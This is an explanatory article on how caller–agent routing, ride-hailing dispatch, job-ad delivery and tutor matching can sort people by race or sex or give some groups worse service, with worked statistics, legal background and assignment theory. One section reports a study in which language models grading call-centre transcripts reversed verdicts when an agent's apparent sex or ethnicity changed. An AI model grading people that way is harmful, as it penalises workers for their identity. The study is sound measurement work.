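# Hidden sorting and discrimination in systems that decide who is paired with whom

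## What a pairing system does

A pairing system is software that decides or strongly influences which member of one group of people deals with which member of another. Call centres use such systems to choose which agent takes a call, ride-hailing companies to choose which driver gets a trip, job platforms to choose who sees a job advert, and tutoring companies to choose a student's tutor. Most of these systems choose pairs by predicting how well each possible pair will do. This method can separate people by race or sex, or give people of one race or sex worse service, even when the software isn't given anyone's race or sex.

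When a woman rings her phone company to cancel her contract and five agents are free, the traditional rule in call centres sends her to the suitable agent who has waited longest. Pairing software replaces that rule. According to *Responsible AI Program* (2026), a brochure from Afiniti, which sells pairing software, the software uses records of earlier, similar calls to predict the outcome of every possible pairing of caller and agent, and chooses an agent in less than 50 milliseconds. The outcome is something the phone company wants, such as a customer who stays, an extra product sold or a promise to pay that the customer keeps. In an example from Fortune's *How Companies Use Your Social Media Data When Taking Your Call* (2017), an agent has had unusual success with young middle-class women who often eat out, so the next caller who fits that description goes to that agent.

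### Scoring the pairs, then choosing among them

Every pairing system gives each possible pair a score, then turns the scores into an assignment, which is the full list of who deals with whom at a given moment.

A pair score is the predicted result of a particular pair, such as the chance that this agent persuades this caller to stay. In call centres, the company that buys the software chooses which result to predict, known as the target. NiCE's *AI Routing*, the help page for a rival product, gives average handle time (how long an agent spends on a call) as an example. Genesys' *Predictive routing overview*, from another large maker of call-centre software, describes a system that allows one target per queue, and handle time is the only one on general release. A system set up to shorten calls will favour pairs who finish quickly, whether because the agent solved the problem or because the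 caller gave up.

The software then needs data on both people. Afiniti lists call records, past outcomes, the client's own customer files, information about agents such as pay and training, and, if the client agrees, consumer data bought from outside vendors. The company excludes data on race, sex and other legally protected characteristics, and it retrains its models every night. Since most callers have never spoken to most agents, a score is largely a guess based on how well the agent got on with people who have similar records. Afiniti also lists clustering among its methods, which groups similar people without anyone naming the groups.

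With one caller and five free agents, the software can simply pick the agent with the highest score. Choosing is harder when several people are waiting on both sides, because giving one person the best partner takes that partner away from everyone else. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* gives an example in which two riders want cars. If the first to ask gets the nearest car, one rider waits two minutes and the other nine, for a total of eleven. If the software holds the requests for a few seconds and considers them as a batch, it can find an arrangement in which each rider waits four minutes, for a total of eight.

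Let s(i, j) be the score for pairing person i with person j. The software looks for the list of pairs that maximizes the sum of the s(i, j), with nobody in more than one pair. Uber minimizes total waiting minutes, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. The sum doesn't show who gains and who loses. In Uber's example, somebody who would have waited two minutes now waits four, a fair trade for saving a stranger five. But the total is the same whether the people who end up worse off come mostly from one group or equally from all groups.

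Call centres face a simpler pairing problem, since at most moments either agents are waiting for calls or callers are waiting for agents. Genesys' *Agent selection process* describes both cases. When agents are waiting, the software ranks them by a mix of predicted score and time since their last call. When callers are waiting, it ranks them for each agent who comes free, by a mix of predicted score and time in the queue. In the company's example, a caller who has waited 35 seconds goes ahead of one who has waited 42. So the score can affect how long callers wait as well as which agent they reach. With three or fewer agents available, the software does no scoring and uses ordinary routing instead.

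Operators can make a system pursue the best total result less strictly. NiCE's clients set how strongly the software favours likely high performers over agents who have had little to do. In an older account of its matching, Uber said it blocked any match in which one person had previously given the other a one-star rating, and let drivers ask for trips towards a destination they chose.

The two steps also affect each other, because the results of today's assignments become the data for tomorrow's scores. A router therefore has to try unpromising pairs now and then to find out whether they really are unpromising. *Learning payoffs while routing in skill-based queues* (van Kempen, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. Each customer must go to a server with the right skills, and the payoff of each kind of match is unknown at the start. The paper proves that its algorithm's regret,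 the payoff lost compared with a router that knew every payoff from the beginning, grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the time elapsed, and that no algorithm could do much better. Software of this kind can thus learn which pairs pay best while losing little payoff, even when they pay best for reasons an employer would be ashamed to write down.

### Four sectors compared

Tutoring and hiring fit the same description less well. Chuck Cohn, whose company Nerdy owns the tutoring platform Varsity Tutors, told Education Week (2022) that its algorithm weighs more than 100 attributes, including subject, schedule, learning needs and personal interests, to make the match more likely to improve learning. This is the company's own description, not a test result. Nerdy has since closed its service for schools, as The 74 reported in *Major Virtual Tutoring Provider Shuts Down; Experts Cite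 Lack of Evidence*, but kept the one it sells directly to families. Other schemes ask participants what they prefer. The system in *Online voluntary mentoring* (2021) considers the preferences of both mentors and students, along with some objective factors. In hiring, a person is paired with a vacancy, and the decisive moment often comes before anyone applies, when a platform picks who will see an advert.

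| Sector | Who meets whom | What the software predicts or optimises | Who can refuse the match | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centres | Caller and agent | A result the client company picks: a sale, a customer who stays, a shorter call | Neither side has a say beforehand; the caller can hang up | The client company sees every pair; caller and agent see their own call |
| Ride-hailing | Rider and driver | Total waiting time across a batch of requests | The driver can decline the offer; the rider can cancel | The ride-hailing company sees every pair; rider and driver see their own trip |
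| Hiring | Job seeker and vacancy | Likely response to an advert, such as a click or an application | The job seeker can ignore the advert; the employer can reject the applicant | The platform sees who got which advert; the employer sees who applied |
| Tutoring | Student and tutor | Fit on subject, schedule and interests; in some schemes, stated preferences | Depends on the scheme | The organiser sees every pair; family and tutor see their own |

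Letting people refuse a match protects them from pairings they dislike, but it also lets them discriminate. If riders cancel more often on drivers of one race, those drivers lose trips even though the dispatch software treats all drivers the same. Uber's one-star rule could have the same effect, one driver at a time, when a rider gives low ratings out of bias.

### The terms

A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law forbids using as a basis for many kinds of unequal treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination in the United States, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other laws cover age and disability.

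A proxy is a recorded variable, such as a postcode or a first name, that carries information about a protected attribute. California's employment rules on automated decisions define a proxy more narrowly, as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with" a protected one (California Civil Rights Council, *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems*, 2025). The difference matters in practice because a model can combine twenty variables that each correlate only weakly with race and infer race rather well from all of them together. It is not obvious whether such a combination counts as a "characteristic" under the California wording.

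Sorting means that pairs form along group lines more often than random pairing would produce. A high share of same-group pairs may therefore mean nothing by itself. If there are two groups, and a share p of callers and a share q of agents belong to the first, random pairing gives a same-group share of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For example, if 20% of callers and 40% of agents are Black and everyone else is white, chance alone puts 56% of calls between people of the same race. An observed share of 56% would show no sorting there, but it would show some in a centre where callers and agents are both evenly split, because chance gives 50%. The comparison also has to use the people available at the time. If most women agents work mornings and most women callers ring in the mornings, the day's totals will show sorting that the software did not cause.

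Two legal terms describe how discrimination happens. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without adequate justification, whatever the intent. *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule applies to both sexes but excludes far more women than men. The employer must then show a real need for it, such as reaching the top shelves. The applicants can still win by identifying a less exclusionary alternative that would also work, such as step stools.

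A rule that sends women callers to women agents because they are women is disparate treatment. A router that uses only postcodes and purchase histories, yet leaves Black agents with fewer calls, raises a question of disparate impact. The second case is typical of pairing systems, and the federal government has been retreating from disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that Title VII reaches only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

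### Three different outcomes

Complaints about pairing systems tend to run together three things that can happen separately.

A pairing system may separate groups and still give them equal results. For example, women callers may mostly reach women agents and men mostly reach men, while both wait equally long and get their problems solved equally often. Some people will object to the separation itself, as they would to separate counters in a shop. In other settings, a same-group match may help. In *The Impact of Tutor Gender Match on Girls' STEM Interest*, Bleiberg, Robinson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 422 ninth-grade algebra students to tutors. Girls with women tutors reported more interest in science and mathematics and passed the course slightly more often.

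A pairing system may give one group worse service, for example by sending callers from poor neighbourhoods mostly to the agents who solve the fewest problems, because its model predicts that those callers will buy little whoever answers. This can happen without separating the pairs by race or sex, since the callers would be worse off even if the weaker agents included people of every race and both sexes.

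Workers may lose income or opportunities because of whom the software sends them. For example, an agent on commission may earn less than an equally skilled colleague if the software sends them mostly callers who rarely buy. The software may also send an agent fewer calls. Genesys' *Configure workload balancing* says that predictive routing can give higher-scored agents more calls and lower-scored agents fewer, which reduces the lower-scored agents' opportunities to learn. With less practice, those agents may keep scoring low. Genesys offers a setting that shifts calls back towards idle agents, but warns that it reduces the gain on the chosen metric.

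An audit can easily find separation, worse service or lost income and miss the other two, because each check needs different data. A check for separation needs the race or sex of both people in each pair. A check for worse service needs the callers' race or sex and the results of their calls, and a check for lost income needs the agents' race or sex, their calls and their pay. For example, a company could find that its Black and white customers are equally satisfied and still not know whether its Black agents are losing income.

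### Why the people affected rarely notice

The woman cancelling her phone contract speaks to one agent. She does not learn that the other four were free, and she cannot tell how the call would have gone with any of them. If the agent is unhelpful, bad luck is as plausible an explanation as any other.

If the software raised the share of calls between people of the same sex from 50% to 60%, a woman who calls six times a year would reach 3.6 women agents on average instead of 3. That shift is large across a million calls, but she could not notice it from her own calls, because sorting exists only in the pattern across many pairs.

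The design of these systems also makes the pairing hard to notice. Afiniti switches its software on and off in short cycles through the day to measure its effect, and neither callers nor agents know which cycle they are in. This helps keep the measurement fair, since people who knew might behave differently, but it also prevents callers and agents from making the one comparison that could reveal a change. Afiniti told TechRadar for *This call center AI system will match you* that agents cannot see the caller's personal information and do not know exactly why they got that caller. An agent may notice a slow week but cannot tell whether a quiet queue or a low score caused it.

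Afiniti gives the client company a full record of which caller spoke to which agent, whether the software was on, and the outcome of each call. But Afiniti does not process customers' protected data, so the client must add race or sex from its own files before it can test for bias. A phone company that has never recorded its customers' race could estimate it from names and addresses, but it would have to choose to do so.

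Discrimination in who sees a job advert leaves little trace. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives the example of an advert delivery system that directs cashier adverts to women and taxi jobs to Black workers. A woman who would have liked to drive a taxi gets no rejection letter, because she didn't know of the job and never applied. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for at least four years, so there may be a record to ask for if she later suspects discrimination.

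## How race and gender enter the predictions

Pairing software learns its scores from the outcomes of earlier pairings. If a customer buys nothing because the agent is a woman, the company's records show only a chat without a sale. The software counts it like any other failure, so the agent's score falls even though nobody has entered her sex.

### Sales lost to customers' prejudice

*Customer Discrimination in the Workplace* (Kelley, Lane and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment measuring how much a female name can reduce an agent's sales at an online travel agency in Sub-Saharan Africa. The company's agents answer questions about flights and hotels in a chat window, where customers see the agent's first name and nothing else about them. From January to October 2019, a program gave each agent a new name every day, choosing male or female with equal chance and then drawing a name from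 a list compiled from local school yearbooks. A browser plug-in hid the name from the agent, so if a customer typed "Steve", the agent saw "Agent". All six agents were women. Because they didn't know which name they had that day, they couldn't adjust their behaviour to it, and any difference in sales had to come from the customers.

In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, Kelley and colleagues analysed 2,655 observations, with customers from 70 countries. They compared each agent's days under a woman's name with the same agent's days under a man's name in the same month. Software allocated the customers, so neither side had chosen the other. When agents used men's names, 7.6% of customers bought something within 48 hours. When they used women's names, the rate was 3.8 points lower, or half as high. If names made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance only about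 three times in a thousand.

Customers rarely harassed agents with either men's or women's names, and they haggled equally often with both. But agents with women's names had to send slightly more messages before a customer replied, and customers who opened with a question about prices were less likely to go on to discuss a booking with them. A manager reading individual transcripts would see only customers losing interest.

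The experiment covered only six agents in one company, although even the least affected agent lost a quarter of her sales under a woman's name. The effect was similar for customers inside and outside Africa. The company rarely knew a customer's sex, so the experiment can't show whether women customers reacted as men did.

The company's ordinary records don't show this bias. In chats outside the experiment, men and women sold at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.3 percentage points on a base of 4.9%. Kelley and colleagues infer that the women in these jobs would outsell the men if customers treated both alike. They call the comparison suggestive, because the experimental chats weren't typical of all the company's sales. If the bias also halves women's sales in ordinary chats, women who match the men's sales would sell nearly twice as much to unprejudiced customers. An auditor who compared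 the average scores of men and women at this company would find no gap and might well approve the software.

A worker's manager can distort the records in the same way. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied new cashiers in 34 shops of a French grocery chain. A computer program set the cashiers' shifts, so they worked under different managers on different days without choosing them. The researchers measured each manager's bias with an Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly a person links North African names with words for incompetence. On days with more biased managers, cashiers with North African or Sub-Saharan African names missed work more often, scanned more slowly and took longer between customers, compared with the change among other cashiers. The biased managers seem to have talked to these cashiers less rather than treated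 them badly.

Averaged over all days, minority cashiers served about as many customers as their colleagues, but with unbiased managers they served 9% more. Software trained on those averages would underrate minority cashiers because it would attribute the effect of biased managers to the cashiers themselves.

Prejudice can also lower the price a customer will pay. *Customer Discrimination* (Bar and Zussman, 2017) found that many Jewish customers in Israel preferred firms with Jewish workers for labour-intensive services, and that firms employing Arab workers charged less. A system trained on those prices to predict revenue per job would predict less for Arab workers.

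Most of these effects lower a worker's results with customers in general. The travel agency's data also contained weak evidence of an interaction effect, a part of the pair's result that depends on the combination and not on either person alone. Such an effect is more useful to a pairing system. Customers outside Africa were 4.2 points less likely to buy from an agent whose name wasn't common in English, while customers in Africa showed no such difference. Chance would produce the gap outside Africa about one time in ten. If the pattern is real, a router with only customers' countries and agents' sales histories would learn to send customers outside Africa to agents with English names.

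### Ratings and grades

Software can predict the ratings customers will give a worker, or use a worker's ratings as an input to its predictions. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of 25 restaurants in one American chain, where customers rated their visit from 0 to 10 on a tablet after paying. The restaurants assigned customers to servers in rotation, so each server had a similar mix of customers. Across 259,281 surveys, after adjusting for experience, speed, workload and time of day, the researchers found that women's ratings were 0.8% lower than men's, and minority servers' ratings were 0.6% lower than white servers'.

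The ratings were so bunched that even small gaps like these changed a server's rank. The median server averaged 8.75, and a drop of 0.1 points would move that server from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. A system that ranks available workers uses that order. The researchers had no measure of servers' accents or manner, which could explain part of the gaps, but the gaps persisted after they took each server's past ratings into account.

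The design of the rating scale also matters. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, written by the researchers behind a 2025 *Nature* paper, describes a home-services platform that used ratings to set pay. Under a five-star scale, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the platform switched to thumbs up or thumbs down without announcing it, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income. They suggest that a customer with a mild prejudice may take one star off good work but will still call it good. Rice Business, the business school of Rice University, reports that 85% of customers already give five stars, so the platform lost little detail by switching. The study covered only men, and a new rating scale does not help with systems that learn from sales.

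Some call centres now have language models, rather than customers, grade their agents, but the grades can still depend on an agent's apparent sex or ethnicity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) of Observe.AI, which sells call-centre software, tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer, about each transcript and about an altered version with the same meaning. Changing the agent's name and pronouns from one sex to the other reversed 6.8% of answers on average. Changing only the ethnicity of the name reversed 6.0%, and adding cultural cues, such as a few words of Spanish, raised that to 9.7%.

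Language models sometimes change their answers even when the input stays the same, so the researchers also had each model grade identical transcripts repeatedly. Claude 4 Sonnet, the steadiest overall, reversed 1.3% of its verdicts on these and 5.4% across all kinds of alteration. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 9.0% and 10.9%, so most of its reversals were noise. These rates count changes in both directions and don't show which group loses. Asking eight of the models to be fair lowered the rate by one to four percentage points in seven of them and didn't help the eighth. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and a company would have to repeat the test on whichever model it uses.

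### Why deleting race and sex fails

The obvious precaution is to keep race and sex out of the data, as Afiniti says it does. A short formula explains why that doesn't keep them out of the scores. Let x be everything the software has on a customer, and let m(x, g) be the average result for customers with that record who belong to group g. A model that predicts as accurately as possible from x alone arrives at

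score(x) = Σ P(g | x) · m(x, g)

where P(g | x) is the chance that a customer with record x belongs to group g, and the sum runs over all the groups. The model doesn't calculate that chance. It averages the results of past customers with similar records, and the mix of groups among them sets the weights. Group membership stops mattering only if all groups with the same record get the same results, or if the record carries no information about the group.

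Most customer records contain many clues to race. A postcode reflects segregated housing, a surname often reflects ancestry, and a recorded call contains the caller's accent. A phone company also has the language a customer picked from the menu and the countries they ring. Combining weak clues makes a guess more accurate. Suppose customers fall into two equal groups, and each of twenty yes-or-no facts is true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other. A guess based on one fact is right 60% of the time. A guess based on the majority of the twenty, with a coin toss for ties, is right 81% of the time if the facts are independent within each group. Real facts overlap, so each adds less, but consumer databases hold far more than twenty.

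Researchers deliberately use the same arithmetic when they need to estimate race. The restaurant study had no record of servers' race or sex, so its researchers ran the servers' names through two programs. The maker of one claims over 95% accuracy for gender and about 75% on average for American ethnic groups.

A better-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a surname with an address. Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set it out in 2009 to help measure gaps in health care where records lacked patients' race. For a person with surname s who lives in neighbourhood n,

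P(g | s, n) = P(g | s) · P(n | g) / Σ P(h | s) · P(n | h)

Here P(g | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group g, which is available from census tables for common surnames. P(n | g) is the share of everyone in group g who lives in that neighbourhood. The denominator sums over every group h so that the probabilities add up to one. The method assumes that, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live.

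In a hypothetical country of 40 million Black people, 200 million white people and 90 million others, half the people with a certain surname are Black, 40% are white and 10% belong to other groups. A person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood of 400 Black residents, 200 white residents and 180 others.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Share of the group living in the neighbourhood | Product | Estimated probability |
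|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 | 10 per million | 5.0 | 89% |
| White | 0.40 | 1 per million | 0.4 | 7% |
| Other | 0.10 | 2 per million | 0.2 | 4% |

The surname alone gives a 50% chance that this person is Black, and the neighbourhood alone gives 51%. Together they give 89%, because both figures are far above the national share of 12%. If the same person lived among 40 Black residents, 1,600 white residents and 180 others, the estimate would fall to 13%.

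Suppose an agent sells to 5% of Black customers and 10% of everyone else. By the first formula, a model given only surnames and addresses will predict a 5.5% chance of a sale to someone with this surname in the first neighbourhood and 9.4% in the second. The prediction for a white person with this surname in the first neighbourhood is also 5.5%.

An auditor who uses surname geocoding to look for bias has to allow for its errors. If the auditor assigns each customer to their most likely group, many Black customers in mostly white suburbs will be counted as white. If people in those suburbs get better service, this removes some well-served customers from the Black group and makes the racial gap look wider than it is.

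The software doesn't have to infer a worker's sex or race from clues. An ID number stands for one person, whose sex and race normally stay the same from call to call, so P(g | x) is 1 for one group and 0 for the others. A model of each worker's history therefore learns how customers react to that worker, including any prejudice. The travel agency's experiment removed this fixed link between worker and group by changing each agent's apparent sex from day to day. In an ordinary company the name stays the same, so the software would attribute the sales a woman lost because of customers' prejudice to the woman herself.

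Telling an agent who sells to 7.6% of customers from one who sells to 3.8% takes about 580 chats with each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. An agent who handles 50 a day reaches that number in twelve working days. The company could drop agent IDs and score agents on their training, pay and length of service, but it would lose most of what it knows about who is good at the job. Pay and training may also reflect past discrimination.

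The name experiments may understate what happens on the phone, where a caller also hears the agent's voice. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, makes a similar point about studies that send employers identical CVs under different names. Both CVs in a pair give the same kind of neighbourhood, so these studies leave out any penalty employers attach to the neighbourhood and probably underestimate the total penalty.

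### Pair effects that aren't real

Sometimes the software learns that two kinds of people do well together when they don't. The result of pairing customer i with worker j has four parts:

result(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + c(i, j)

μ is the overall average, a(i) is what this customer adds whoever serves them, b(j) is what this worker adds whoever they serve, and c(i, j) is the interaction effect. To estimate an interaction between two groups of customers and two groups of workers, an analyst takes the gap between the customer groups when the first group of workers serves them, and subtracts the gap when the second group does. The subtraction cancels a and b, but only if both groups of workers met the same mix of customers.

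A dispute over newborn deaths depended on that condition. *Physician–Patient Racial Concordance and Disparities in Birthing Mortality for Newborns* (Greenwood, Hardeman and colleagues, 2020) examined 1.8 million hospital births in Florida between 1992 and 2015. Black newborns died more often than white newborns, but the gap was roughly half as large when the doctor in charge was Black. The researchers adjusted for many factors, including the 65 most common diagnoses.

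Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–Patient Racial Concordance and Newborn Mortality*, reproduced the apparent benefit of a Black doctor for Black newborns, then added a variable for whether the baby weighed under 1,500 grams at birth. Babies that small account for a large share of newborn deaths, and White doctors treated a disproportionate share of the Black babies in this group. The first analysis missed this factor because hospitals record very low birth weight under many separate codes, each too rare to make the list of common diagnoses. With birth weight in the model, the apparent benefit became much weaker and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

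An invented example shows how this works. Suppose 20% of very small babies die and 0.2% of other babies die, whoever treats them. Very small babies make up 3% of the Black newborns whom white doctors treat, 1.5% of the Black newborns whom Black doctors treat, and 1% of the white newborns whom either treat. Per 100,000 births in each group, 794 Black newborns die under white doctors and 497 under Black doctors, compared with 398 white newborns under either. The racial gap is therefore 396 deaths under white doctors and 99 under Black doctors, which is three quarters smaller, although every doctor in the example is equally good with both groups.

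The reanalysis removes the support that these data seemed to give for an effect of the doctor's race, but it doesn't prove that there is none. Adjusting for birth weight is right here because the doctor takes over too late to affect it. The tutoring trial in the previous section avoided the problem by assigning tutors to girls at random, so that women and men tutors could expect similar students.

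Pairing software faces the newborn problem all the time, because companies seldom assign work at random. If a phone company sends its angriest callers to its most experienced agents, and an outage means that most of that week's angry callers come from one district, the experienced agents will seem to get on badly with people from that district. The software can correct for this only if it has a variable for the outage.

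Small samples can produce the same mistake without any hidden variable. A centre with 200 agents that sorts callers into 50 kinds has 10,000 combinations, so a million calls give each combination only 100. If every combination truly led to a sale 7.6% of the time, the observed rates would still vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. If the software chose the agent with the highest observed rate from five who were free, that rate would average 10.7%, but the agent's true rate would still be 7.6%. Careful developers adjust estimates from small samples towards the overall average. If they don't, and the kinds of caller follow postcodes, the software can separate people by race without increasing sales.

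### Learning only from the pairs it makes

A company records results only for the pairs that its software makes, so an early mistake can keep it from collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. Suppose two agents would each sell on 7.6% of calls in the long run. After 100 calls each, the first has made ten sales and the second five, and luck alone produces a gap that wide about one time in five. Software that always picks the agent with the higher score then sends every call to the first agent whenever both are free. As the first agent takes more calls, that agent's rate settles towards 7.6%, which is still above 5%, so the second agent gets few calls and has little chance to show that the 5% was bad luck.

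In this example, agents fall behind by luck. Where customers buy less from women out of prejudice, women start out behind more often than equally skilled men. This prejudice can also lower the scores of new recruits, because they have no history and the software has to estimate their scores from agents with similar records, including agents whose sales suffered from it.

Other feedback loops run outside the software. According to *Resilience through resistance*, a paper on how platform workers deal with algorithmic control, workers with high customer ratings can get more work, and those with low ratings may face penalties or lose their accounts automatically. In the test of call-grading models, adding notes from earlier coaching, such as "needs more empathy", before a transcript reversed 16.4% of the models' verdicts, more than any change to the agent's identity did. One harsh review can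 therefore make the next one harsher, and both may end up in the data a company uses to train its pairing software.

The usual remedy is to pair a small share of cases at random, say one call in twenty. The second agent in the example then keeps getting some calls, so the estimate can recover. Random pairing also addresses the newborn problem, since every agent's random calls come from the same mix of callers, apart from chance differences. The off periods in Afiniti's on/off cycles produce data close to what random pairing would give.

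If pairing raises sales by 5%, assigning one call in twenty at random instead gives up only about a quarter of one percent of sales. But estimating interaction effects reliably takes a lot of data. On a base of 7.6%, detecting that one group of callers does one percentage point better with one group of agents takes about 22,000 calls in each of the four combinations, or 88,000 in all. A centre with a million calls a month would collect that many random calls in just under two months, but a tutoring company with a few thousand students might never collect enough data.

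Random pairing can't remove the customers' prejudice. The travel agency's software gave customers no choice of agent, and they still bought half as much when the agent appeared under a woman's name. Randomly paired calls would let a company measure that difference more accurately, and a model trained on them would predict it more accurately. Random pairing also doesn't correct a biased rating or grade, because the customer or language model still makes that judgement after the pair has met.

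To remove the prejudice from the scores, a company has to change what customers can see or what the software predicts. Kelley and colleagues suggest giving agents gender-neutral names or no names at all, though they warn that hiding which agents are women may help the prejudice persist. On the phone, customers would still hear the agent's voice. They also suggest that companies pool bonuses among staff, as restaurants do with tips. Pooling would spread the lost income more evenly, but a router trained on each agent's sales would still give the women lower scores than they deserve.

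## Why the highest-scoring assignment separates groups

After scoring the possible pairs, the software chooses among them. That choice can separate two groups completely even when the scores of same-group and mixed pairs differ by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

### Scores that only add up

The software has to find the list of pairs with the highest total score, which mathematicians call the assignment problem. Suppose there are n callers and n agents, and everyone has to be in exactly one pair. Ten callers and ten agents can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, but standard methods find the best assignment without trying them all.

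Now suppose the scores contain no interaction effect, so that s(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j). Every caller and every agent appears once in any assignment, so the total is always

nμ + Σ a(i) + Σ b(j)

When agents' and callers' effects on sales simply add up, a company gains nothing by choosing who meets whom, however much the agents and callers differ. Suppose one caller has a 10% chance of buying from the weaker of two agents, another has a 20% chance, and the stronger agent adds five percentage points with either caller. If the stronger agent takes the first caller, the chances are 15% and 20%. If that agent takes the second caller, they are 10% and 25%. Either way, the company can expect 0.35 sales in total. Graham, Imbens and Ridder (2014), in *Complementarity and aggregate implications of assortative matching*, make the same point about production in general. Reassigning the same people adds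 no resources, so it can change average output only if their contributions don't simply add up.

With interaction effects, the total has one more term, the sum of c(i, j) over the chosen pairs, and only this term depends on the assignment. Caller 1 belongs with agent 1, and caller 2 with agent 2, if

s(1, 1) + s(2, 2) > s(1, 2) + s(2, 1)

The caller and agent effects appear on both sides and cancel.

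The assignment with the highest total may leave out the highest-scoring pair. *A Theory of Marriage* (Becker, 1974) gives an example with two men and two women. The first man would produce 8 with the first woman and 4 with the second, and the second man would produce 9 with the first woman and 7 with the second. Pairing the second man with the first woman produces 9 but leaves the other two people with 4, for a total of 13. The other arrangement produces 8 + 7 = 15.

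### A one-point advantage for same-group pairs

Suppose groups A and B each have 50 callers and 50 agents. A same-group pair makes a sale 21% of the time and a mixed pair 20%. Random pairing puts half the callers with an agent from their own group, which gives 20.5 sales per 100 calls. Pairing everyone within their own group gives 21, the highest possible total, and only complete separation reaches it. Callers in both groups buy slightly more often than under random pairing, so an auditor who compared the groups' results would find neither group worse off.

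If m of the 100 pairs are same-group, the expected number of sales is 20 + 0.01m. Each additional same-group pair adds a hundredth of a sale, whether there are already 10 of them or 90, so the total keeps rising until no mixed pairs remain. An advantage of a thousandth of a percentage point would lead to the same assignment, although the company would then gain only one sale per 200,000 calls compared with random pairing. If mixed pairs had that advantage instead, the software would pair every caller with an agent from the other group.

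This all-or-nothing result goes back to a 1957 paper by the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann on assigning factories to locations. Heckman's 2023 lecture notes on that paper, *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, work through the case of two workers and two firms. Even if the workers can split their time between the firms, the best plan generally has each of them work full-time at one. Shapley and Shubik state in *The Assignment Game I* that, for any number of people, an assignment of whole pairs still reaches the highest total even if people can divide their time.

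### Strong agents for the callers who gain most

Suppose instead that 50 of the agents are strong and 50 are weak, whatever their race or sex. Strong agents sell to 30% of callers in group A and 20% of callers in group B. Weak agents sell to 20% of callers in group A and 15% in group B. A strong agent therefore raises the chance of a sale by ten percentage points with an A caller but five with a B caller, so total sales are highest when every strong agent is assigned to group A.

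| Share of calls that end in a sale | Random pairing | Highest-scoring assignment |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 21.25% | 22.5% |
| Group A callers | 25% | 30% |
| Group B callers | 17.5% | 15% |
| Strong agents | 25% | 30% |
| Weak agents | 17.5% | 15% |

B callers do worse under the highest-scoring assignment than under random pairing, although they too do better with strong agents. The gap between the groups doubles, from 7.5 points to 15. If the scores predicted solved problems instead of sales, more B callers would hang up with their problem unsolved. Weak agents on commission also earn less.

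The software gives strong agents to the group that gains more percentage points from them, even when the other group gains more in proportion. If B callers bought 4% of the time from weak agents and 12% from strong ones, a strong agent would triple their rate but raise the A callers' rate by only half, from 20% to 30%. The A callers would still get the strong agents, because they gain ten points and the B callers gain eight. Heckman gives a similar example with workers and firms, and concludes that opportunity cost, the output that a pair's members would have added elsewhere, determines the best assignment, not absolute or comparative advantage.

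Afiniti's patents allow for this kind of loss. In one, Khatri describes an assignment that may bring "a less favorable outcome for the contact assigned to the agent" while raising the call centre's overall performance. A contact is a caller or anyone else who gets in touch.

Another Afiniti patent, *Techniques for behavioral pairing in a contact center system* (Kan, Klugerman and Riley, 2018), illustrates the effect with invented numbers for three agents and three types of customer. The types make up 50%, 30% and 20% of calls. The best agent keeps 30%, 28% and 15% of these customers, by type, the middle agent 30%, 24% and 10%, and the weakest agent 25%, 20% and 9%. Under ordinary routing, with a third of the calls going to each agent, the company keeps 23.6% of its callers. The best assignment with the same workloads keeps 24.6%. It sends five-sixths of the callers who are hardest to keep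 to the weakest agent, and the share of those callers who stay falls from 11.3% to 10%.

### Becker's sorting result

Becker, who first published the theory in 1973, asked when people who are alike will marry each other. Men differ in one trait, Am, and women in another, Af, and a couple's output Z rises with both. Z covers children, companionship and health as well as income. If increasing both traits together adds more to output than the sum of increasing each alone, the traits are complements, and the highest total comes from pairing the highest man with the highest woman, the next with the next, and so on down. In symbols, the condition is

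∂²Z / ∂Am ∂Af > 0

If the expression is negative, the highest should pair with the lowest. Becker expected this for wages, because a low earner gives up less pay by spending time at home. If the expression is zero, every arrangement gives the same total, as in the additive case.

Becker counts race among the traits, along with intelligence, religion and height. His theory depends only on how much each couple would produce, not on why. If customers of a call centre buy less from agents of another race, race would therefore be a complementary trait.

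Some pairing software applies Becker's rule almost directly. Kan and colleagues mention an approach that orders agents and caller types separately, then pairs them along the diagonal. A later Afiniti patent with the same title, *Techniques for behavioral pairing in a contact center system* (Chishti, 2022), describes ranking callers and agents and comparing their positions.

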